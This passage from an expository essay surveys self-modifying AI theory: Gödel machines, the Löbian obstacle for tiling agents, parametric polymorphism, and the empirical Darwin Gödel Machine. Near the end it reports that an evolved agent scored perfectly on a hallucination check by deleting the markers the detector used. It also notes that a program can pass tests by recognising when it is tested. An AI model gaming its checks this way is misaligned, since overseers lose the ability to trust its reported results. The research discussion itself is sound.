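- arithmetic and probability theory.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines or delete a line to save memory, but they have no instruction for adding an arbitrary line, so every line is a theorem. They can also read part of the machine's memory and add its current contents as a time-stamped theorem. This helps because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output.

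Each of these small programs can also write a candidate replacement, the "switchprog". The machine hands control to the switchprog once the last line of a proof has this form:

```
utility of switching to the switchprog at time t
    > utility of continuing with the present program at time t
```

The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time.

The searcher gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of the running time. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰. If that program could write a proof in a thousand steps, the searcher may need around 10²³ steps to find it. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of growth because this slowdown factor stays the same however hard the proofs become. A rewrite could reduce the factor, but the machine must first find that rewrite using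 the original search.

### What the optimality theorem promises

"Continuing with the present program" includes continuing to search, so it covers every rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that if the formal system is consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

Consistency is not quite enough, because the comparison of utilities must be true and a consistent system can prove falsehoods. Suppose a machine that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA) will receive an enormous reward when a search for a contradiction in PA finds one. The machine can prove that the search will succeed, so it might rewrite itself to give up everything else and wait. If PA is consistent, it will wait forever. The theorem therefore needs a formal system that is sound about such comparisons and whose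 assumptions about the environment are true.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself, since it covers only the rewrites that take place. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions, no proof that would justify a rewrite exists. In simple cases, one does. If pressing a lever repeatedly gives the greatest possible reward, the machine can easily prove that it should switch to a program that presses the lever. A participant in the 2011 discussion *AI reflection problem* points out that the machine then switches directly to the best strategy without ever improving its proof searcher. In harder cases, the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the machine may be unable to find a proof that a rewrite is better than any further searching. The participant sees no reason why the search should ever end in those cases.

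This does not worry Schmidhuber, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt a method because it works in trials. Another participant in the 2011 discussion notes that the machine could not even tentatively use RSA, a standard encryption method, without a proof that nobody can break it. The machine assigns probabilities to states of the environment but not to open mathematical questions.

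Schmidhuber suggests that the machine may easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. That is plausible if the saved time goes to the problem solver. If the time goes into finding further rewrites sooner, the machine also has to show that those rewrites will be good, when all it has to go on is that each will come with a proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) isolate this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They study agents that approve building similar successors with the same goals, and call such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats.

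Consider an agent that takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. Its goal is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. For each action b available to the successor, let Safe(b) be the sentence "if the successor takes action b, no disaster follows".

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor takes action b only if T proves Safe(b).
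2. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove that whatever action the successor takes is safe.
3. The natural way to get from step 1 to step 2 is the implication Prov_T(Safe(b)) → Safe(b), for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it already proves Safe(b).

If T is sound, it therefore cannot prove the implication for any dangerous action. The agent also cannot use T to show that the successor will never find a proof of Safe(b) when b is dangerous, because a consistent T cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in T. If the successor's search has a time limit, the agent can run the whole search itself, but then the faster successor saves it no work.

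The Löbian obstacle arises even when the successor's code is not in doubt. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence, the machine learns only that the sentence is provable. It must check the proof line by line before it can act, although it already knows the check will succeed.

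A designer could let the machine act on Prov_T(φ) whenever it may act on φ. This is the reflection rule applied to actions, and Weaver agrees that it deals with the assistant. But suppose the machine proves "φ, or T proves φ" without proving either half. Either half would justify the action, but neither of the machine's two rules lets it act.

### Giving each generation a weaker theory

Each agent could build a successor that reasons one step lower in a sequence of increasingly strong theories that starts with PA. Let T0 be PA, and let each later theory add uniform reflection for the one before, which gives the agent a single statement about all of the successor's possible actions. An agent that reasons in T100 can prove that whatever T99 proves safe is safe, so it can approve a successor that uses T99. That successor can approve one that uses T98, and so on. After a hundred generations,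 the current agent reasons in PA and cannot approve a successor that also reasons in PA, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Each generation can also no longer prove some theorems that the previous one could, including the consistency of the theory it uses. Starting at a higher stage only delays the end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at stage ω, for example, can choose a successor at any finite stage, even the billionth, but that choice limits the number of further steps.

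### Comparing theorems

Wei Dai had earlier proposed that the agent need not prove that the successor's theorems are true. In one participant's version, in *AI reflection problem*, the agent proves only that the successor's theory has the same theorems as its own, which is trivial if both use T. Milawa similarly compares each new checker with the first.

The comparison is enough for Milawa because a checker only has to produce theorems, whereas an agent also has to act on them. If the successor proves Safe(b), the agent learns that it could have proved Safe(b) too, but this again gives it only Prov_T(Safe(b)), not Safe(b) itself.

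Suppose the agent assumes that T is consistent when it judges actions. For a Π1 safety claim, Con(T) lets the agent infer Safe(b) from Prov_T(Safe(b)). But the successor should follow the same new rule, so it acts on whatever T + Con(T) proves safe. To approve that successor, the agent would need the consistency of T + Con(T), and it has assumed only Con(T). As a critic in the discussion says, the agent could replicate its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that lets it do so.

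Another participant suggests dividing the machine in two. A fixed program, M, searches for proofs and replaces a second program, O, whenever it proves that another program would be better. M never changes, so it never has to approve a new version of itself. This works as long as O cannot interfere with M. If O acts in the same world and could damage or alter M's hardware, M has to consider what would happen to its own reasoning, and the problem returns.

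### A parameter that stays the same

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's method of "parametric polymorphism" replaces the countdown with an unspecified number κ. Let T_κ be PA with a new name κ and an axiom for every formula φ:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

T_κ includes these same axioms, but it is consistent if PA is sound. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all theorems of T_κ are true when κ is n, then the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true when κ is n + 1. By induction, the theorems of T_κ are true for every natural number κ.

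In one form of the method, an agent acts only if it proves that no disaster will follow within the next κ steps. Suppose its action is to build a successor that takes over one step later, uses the same theory and follows the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, and from the axiom the agent can prove that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the step before the successor takes over, that makes κ steps. The agent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way, without the theory ever getting weaker.

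One commenter on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* suspects that the chain must still end because some agent will discover that κ is too small. Another replies that no agent ever discovers anything about κ, which is right because the theorems hold for every value of κ.

The method suits goals that can be stated with a deadline. The agent proves only that there will be no disaster for κ steps, although we can see from outside that the argument works for every κ and so there will never be one. For a goal without a deadline, such as eventually finding a cure, the agent can rely on its successor's proof only if κ > 0, which T_κ cannot prove. According to the announcement of the tiling paper, its techniques avoid the obstacle but address the underlying puzzles "only partially".

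Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related technique, model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4 in 2015. They extended their reflection principle for HOL with an infinite hierarchy of very large sets. Their work shows that software can carry out this kind of reasoning in full detail. But HOL4 cannot prove that the hierarchy exists, so whoever builds the agent must assume it.

### Assertible instead of true

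Weaver adds to a theory a predicate "assertible", meant to express that a sentence has a perfect justification. Its rules include the following:

- If φ, then φ is assertible.
- If φ(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible.
- Every main axiom of the system is assertible.

The system has no rule for inferring φ from "φ is assertible", and the law "A or not A" does not apply to sentences that contain the new predicate. If it did, the system could use a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" to prove that a contradiction is assertible.

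The system proves by induction on the length of proofs that all of its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible. Like PA, it proves that for every n it has a proof of the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by the second rule so is the general statement. PA has no such rule, which is why Artemov's selector proofs stop before the general statement. "φ, or the system proves φ" is no longer a problem, since φ is assertible in both cases.

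An agent could then act whenever it proves that safety is assertible. If its successor does the same, the agent learns that "safety is assertible" is itself assertible, so its rule has to allow for another "assertible" with each generation. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on.

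Weaver proves this from outside the system, assuming soundness. The rules barely constrain what "assertible" means, since they all hold even if every sentence, including 0 = 1, counts as assertible. The system therefore cannot prove of any sentence that it is not assertible, and an agent that reasons in it cannot prove that assertible claims of safety are true.

### Logics of belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for the obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds with "the agent believes φ" in place of Prov_T(φ) if the agent can consider self-referential sentences, believes all theorems, believes what follows from its beliefs by modus ponens, and believes that it believes whatever it believes. The most common logic of belief, KD45, satisfies the last three conditions and has an axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction.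 The agent believes this axiom, so if it can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach assumes that an agent resembling a human reasoner meets the first three conditions, so whether a logic runs into the obstacle depends on the last. The paper presents two logics with relaxed axioms that Ahrenbach calls Löb-safe. A designer cannot use such a logic for a machine whose beliefs are the theorems of PA, because for that machine the last condition is D3, which PA proves.

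Ahrenbach also mentions a use for Löb's theorem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two programs can read each other's source code, and each cooperates exactly if T proves that the other does. Let C be the sentence "both cooperate". If T proves C, it proves that each program cooperates, so both do. T can prove this implication, Prov_T(C) → C, so by Löb's theorem it proves C, and both programs cooperate.

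### Agents that do not need proof

The obstacle affects agents that require a proof of safety. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent only needs to expect its successor to choose well. Armstrong did not show that any such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, in several versions of updateless decision theory, where an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations.

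An agent can safely let an untrusted program suggest actions as long as it checks the accompanying proofs, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. Probabilistic evidence, however, can be one-sided, and further evidence can reverse the conclusion it supports. According to Yudkowsky, this is why separating the program that suggests from the one that verifies fails for agents that maximise expected utility.

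Yudkowsky argues for proof because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. Mathematical proofs from true axioms don't add this risk at each step. But Yudkowsky concedes that the formal model is very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compares it to describing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. A critic in the comments thinks there are so many possible AI designs that work on this one is unlikely to matter.

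### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known working system named after Schmidhuber's machine uses no proofs about its rewrites. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It starts with one coding agent, a program that calls a language model and gives it tools to read, edit and run code, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
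2. Let the parent examine records of its failures and edit its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether programs can repair faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and a way to compare several attempted solutions. The language model stayed the same, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents. The design resembles the 2011 suggestion of a fixed program M that improves a second program O, but it uses tests instead of proofs.

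In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that the tasks came from, and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The same language model produced the scores of 20% and 50%, so memorised answers alone do not explain the improvement, but they make it harder to tell how much of it reflects better programming.

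The Huxley–Gödel Machine (October 2025), which Schmidhuber helped develop, chooses parents by their descendants' scores, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues combine the agent that solves tasks and the agent that rewrites it into one program, which can also edit its own procedure for making improvements. This design is meant for tasks where, unlike in coding, getting better at the task does not also make an agent better at editing itself.

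All these systems can make progress where a Gödel machine might search forever. This is strong evidence that self-improving software does not have to overcome the Löbian obstacle first. It is unclear whether such software can do without proof when a mistake would be catastrophic, because tests can miss faults. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs has about a one in twenty chance of passing a thousand random tests, and a faulty program that recognises when it is being tested can pass all of them.

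Selection can also favour agents that defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to reduce cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection program relied on. The researchers noticed this by reading the records of the changes.

### Can verified safety survive self-improvement?

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine whether a system certified safe today will remain safe after its next self-modification, and that only a "narrow" system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

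The first claim is correct and follows from the halting problem. Call a program safe if it never prints 0. Given any program p, let q run p with its output hidden and print 0 if p halts. Then q is safe exactly if p never halts, so no algorithm can decide which programs are safe. This is a case of Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A program that prints nothing and then replaces itself with q is safe before the replacement, but it stays safe afterwards only if p never halts.

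This rules out a general method, because Gumbau Mezquita defines a verifier as an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. A verifier that may answer "not proved" does not have to meet that condition, so a self-improving system could use one and reject every rewrite for which it finds no proof. It would miss some good rewrites, as a Gödel machine does.

The same limitation affects the preprint's answer to the proposal that AI systems run only on finite hardware and always halt. Gumbau Mezquita cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can list the sentences true in all finite structures. But verifying a particular computer does not require a guarantee for all finite structures. The preprint accepts that one can verify a fixed system at a given moment, although the calculation may be impractically long.

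The second claim does not follow. Consider a sequence of programs that all pass their output through the same filter, which replaces every 0 with a 1. Each program may rewrite the next in any way that leaves the filter in place. PA proves that no program in the sequence ever prints 0, even though their behaviour can keep changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such shields and says that they sacrifice the generality of self-modification. They do, since no program may remove the filter, but the programs inside it can still compute anything else. A filter also has to detect unsafe output, which is the harder limitation, because nobody knows how to write one for most of the harm an AI system could do.

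A powerful system may be needed to find a proof that a rewrite is safe, but a kernel as small as HOL Light's can check it. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by a second AI leads to a regress, because any system able to audit a general AI would itself be general and need a supervisor. This argument overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one.

The Löbian obstacle is narrower than Rice's theorem, but it affects particular programs. An agent that reasons in T cannot approve a successor merely because the successor will act on proofs in T. It can approve a successor that has the filter, because the proof that the successor never prints 0 depends only on the filter's code, not on whether the successor's reasoning is sound.
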